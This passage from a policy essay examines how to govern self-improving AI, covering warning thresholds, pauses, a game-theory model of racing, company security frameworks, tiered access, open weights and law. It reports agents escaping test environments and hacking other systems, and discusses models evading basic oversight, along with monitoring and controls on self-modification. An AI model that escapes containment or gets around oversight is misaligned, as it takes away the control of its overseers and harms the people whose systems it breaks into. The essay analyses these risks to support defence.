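- quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that results, including risks from models it uses only internally
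- protect its critical software from well-funded hackers, insiders and the agents themselves

Understanding and monitoring the agents helps prevent them from escaping, and the security measures help prevent both escape and theft. Disclosure gives the government time to respond, but does not prevent either.

Anthropic may already have passed the first of these thresholds. Clymer and colleagues define it as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. In Anthropic's March survey, the median estimate was that staff could produce about four times as much with AI. At that rate, giving up AI would reduce their output by about three quarters, while laying off half the staff would reduce it by roughly half. Any multiple above two would also pass the threshold, although developers have misjudged their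 own gains before.

The main weakness of Clymer and colleagues' proposal is that it binds nobody. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits until it crosses a threshold to start preparing will not have them ready in time.

Someone would still have to decide which signs should trigger action. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, runs the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which aims to identify usable thresholds and work out who should respond when a system crosses one. The institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on what should prompt closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the underlying problem of how to distinguish routine AI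 development from recursive self-improvement.

In October 2026, Conitzer was in a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement. The experts' suggestions ranged widely, from fixing security flaws to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a faster version of existing AI, and others a system whose actions people could no longer understand. A threshold that suits the first outcome would probably come too late for the second.

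### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Brakel responded for the Future of Life Institute to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling advanced AI. Brakel wanted immediate limits on the use of self-improvement (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments could build these tools without yet deciding to use them to slow development.

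Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue for this approach. If automated research made AI improve much faster, people would have less time to prepare for each new danger and would find it harder to supervise the work. They propose identifying the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging companies to move staff and compute from those into safety, defence and practical uses of AI. They say innovation overall need not slow down, because the same resources could speed up other fields.

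A badly designed pause could do damage. Fist and Khan give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow risky research but also block uses of AI that could help the economy or solve social problems. They expect politicians to turn to such measures if a crisis comes before better ones are ready. One of the seven goals of their own plan is to extend the American lead in AI. A longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks, but if American companies extend it by building more capable systems, those risks will also arrive sooner.

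On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better protections, including safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, and urged federal pauses in AI training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the decision, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and govern AI, so people can change it.

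Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release keeps the model from customers, including criminal ones. It doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the model for its own research, and it leaves the weights on servers that thieves could attack. Unreleased models can also break into systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

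### Whether a rival would stop

A company or country that holds back may fear that a rival will go ahead anyway. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players, each of whom can start self-improvement or hold back. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each suffers 2r.

| | B starts | B holds back |
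|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A holds back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets 1 − 2r by starting and −r by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back. So if r is below 1, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if r is above ½ and both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each would get if both held back.

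The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between ½ and 1. Each player does best by starting, but both would prefer that neither did. In Conitzer's example, r = ¾, both start and each ends up with −½. There is no dilemma at r = ¼, where both gain from starting, or at r = 3/2, where starting hurts the player who does it more than it helps them.

The result changes if a second attempt adds no risk, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. Each player then gets 1 − r when both start. At r = 3/2, each player does best to hold back if the other holds back, but to start if the other starts, because the danger is then already there. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other is no safer without them.

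Conitzer suspects that the truth is somewhere in between, and the same method covers that case. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, each player gets 1 − 1.5r when both start.

| Damage added by a second attempt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| r | r between ½ and 1 | Never |
| ½r | r between ⅔ and 1 | r between 1 and 2 |
| None | Never | r above 1 |

Any agreement to pause needs penalties if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating. Reliable inspection might be enough in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Conitzer thinks the common argument that "the other player is going to do it anyway" fits the stag hunt better.

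The game leaves out the possibility that the players disagree about r. A company that puts it at ¼ will start even if its rival puts it at 3/2 and would gladly stop. Criminals are also unlikely to join an agreement. Their absence mattered little for general self-improvement in 2026, because no known gang could afford the compute, but it would matter more in a long pause if costs kept falling.

### Securing the system

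Companies that go ahead with self-improving systems can still try to contain them and protect them from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published policies on severe risks. All three have rules for models that speed up AI research.

Google bases its recommendations on RAND's security levels. It recommends what it calls level 2+ for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, which already covers most criminals. Google recommends level 3, with controls that stop anyone from getting access alone, once a model has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It recommends level 4, which may include isolating the weights, for a model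 that could replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost.

Google also sets a lower threshold for the risk of escape. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

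Google can accept weaker security than these recommendations call for if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that the April framework was still Google's newest in late September. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Based on that finding, the level 3 recommendation would not yet apply.

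Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own research in November, when it announced that it had met its threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the April version, separates what the company will do at that point from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans are to:

- research unusual ways of protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
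- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for harmful aims
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards
- publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing these goals whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished part of this work in October, almost three months early, when it completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The system helps protect against dishonest customers, but not against someone who has stolen the model's weights.

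The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the developer's models or stealing their weights. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic estimates that this would require security close to RAND's level 4, and it won't promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

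Anthropic has amended the policy three times since April and lists the version of 8 July as current. The April and May changes mostly concerned outside review and the threshold for biological weapons.

A threshold that depends on judgement can also trigger late, and METR thought this might have happened with Anthropic's July models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that even in November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

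The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the firmest written promise. It requires stronger security once a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. If a model could automate AI research completely, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. All three companies therefore make some of their security depend on what their rivals do.

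Security around a self-improving system does not stop it from changing itself in harmful ways. Gong and colleagues recommend limits on what such a system can modify, independent approval of its updates, records of where each change came from, and a way to undo harmful changes. These controls address the risk of the system escaping, but a thief who obtained it could switch them all off.

### Vetting the customers

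In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, and gives selected users access through a scheme called Fairwind.

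The case for tiered access is that defenders and criminals often need the same skill. A security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a model that refuses to look for flaws can't help either group find them. With vetting, the company can give security teams access first and close any account that turns out to belong to a criminal.

But the company has to protect every route to the restricted version. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April got in through contractors, without any vetting. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, a thief who stole the public version's weights and removed the safeguards would probably get most of the restricted abilities too. The arrangement also loses its value when a comparable open model appears. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a study of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and "the spread of advanced cyber capabilities",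 so the company is evidently watching for this.

### Publishing the weights

Supporters of open release see restricted access as a danger in itself. If only a few companies have the best models, everyone else depends on them for protection and has little power to resist them. Fist and Khan worry that faster AI progress would widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. They point to earlier abuses of corporate power, such as the United Fruit Company's lobbying for a military coup in Guatemala. Openness can also help defence, because a hospital or a volunteer programmer can run an open model without anyone's permission.

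Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access can strengthen defences, share the benefits of AI and reduce the concentration of power. But they recommend caution once models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, until someone has shown that society can withstand the resulting attacks. Because such a system could keep improving after its release, the people who approved the release could not know how capable it would become.

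A developer can also reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish it. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain and likely to become clearer. That reason is weaker for a model that resembles several others already available, since publishing one more adds little risk.

Waiting to publish also works only if other developers wait. Suppose five developers have similar models and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so a cautious developer can delay the spread but not prevent it. Outside inspectors and wider vetted access would address part of the concern about concentrated power without giving criminals the weights.

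### Law and diplomacy

Unlike companies, governments can bind all the developers in their territory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

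On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would concern these escapes rather than theft. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has little power over the test environments where these escapes happened. The threat of a fine could push companies to guard their weights better, but it would not deter thieves.

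In October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the stated aims. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

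Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, stricter Chinese licensing could slow publication more than any American rule. But an exemption leaves existing models available, and simpler licensing may allow new ones to be published. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

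The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

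The reported points of agreement concern human control in general, not criminals or other groups outside government. Yet the two governments may find it easier to discuss criminals than their own rivalry. Neither gains if a gang obtains a self-improving system, and the gang could attack either country. They could warn each other about a theft without revealing much about their own models. An agreement to limit self-improvement would be harder, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Fist and Khan therefore recommend that the US speed up work on technology for verifying what AI developers are doing.

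### Preparing for a leak

Any barrier may fail, so some proposals aim to reduce the harm after a system escapes or criminals obtain it. It is best to start this work before a leak. Fist and Khan describe a US government programme that gives defenders 30 days of early access to new models, so that they can find and patch flaws before attackers get the same abilities. Anthropic offers a service that searches open-source software for flaws at the maintainers' request.

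Fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. More money for the people who write and install patches might therefore help more than another tool for finding flaws. Patching a flaw prevents both worms and gangs from using it.

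After a theft, the authorities could also try to keep the thieves from getting computing power. This would work better against self-improvement than against ordinary use. A group that only wants to run a stolen model needs so few chips that a cloud company could easily mistake it for a small business. Improving the model's general abilities would take far more chips, and few customers rent that many. Thieves could spread the work over hijacked accounts, but the account owners would see the charges on their bills.

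Cloud companies can look for a stolen model only if they know about the theft. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. Google now aims to inform the authorities if a model creates a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety, but Google decides whether a risk qualifies. A company whose weights have been stolen may want to keep quiet to protect its reputation, which is a good argument for a legal duty to report. Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new powers to act quickly on what they learn.

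Police can't recover every copy of a stolen model, but they can still arrest the people using it, as they did with the operators of the Latvian SIM farm, seize their servers and trace their money. This works best against gangs that need customers, payments and rented equipment. It would do much less against a small group that wanted destruction and needed to succeed only once. If a program escaped, police would have nobody to arrest.
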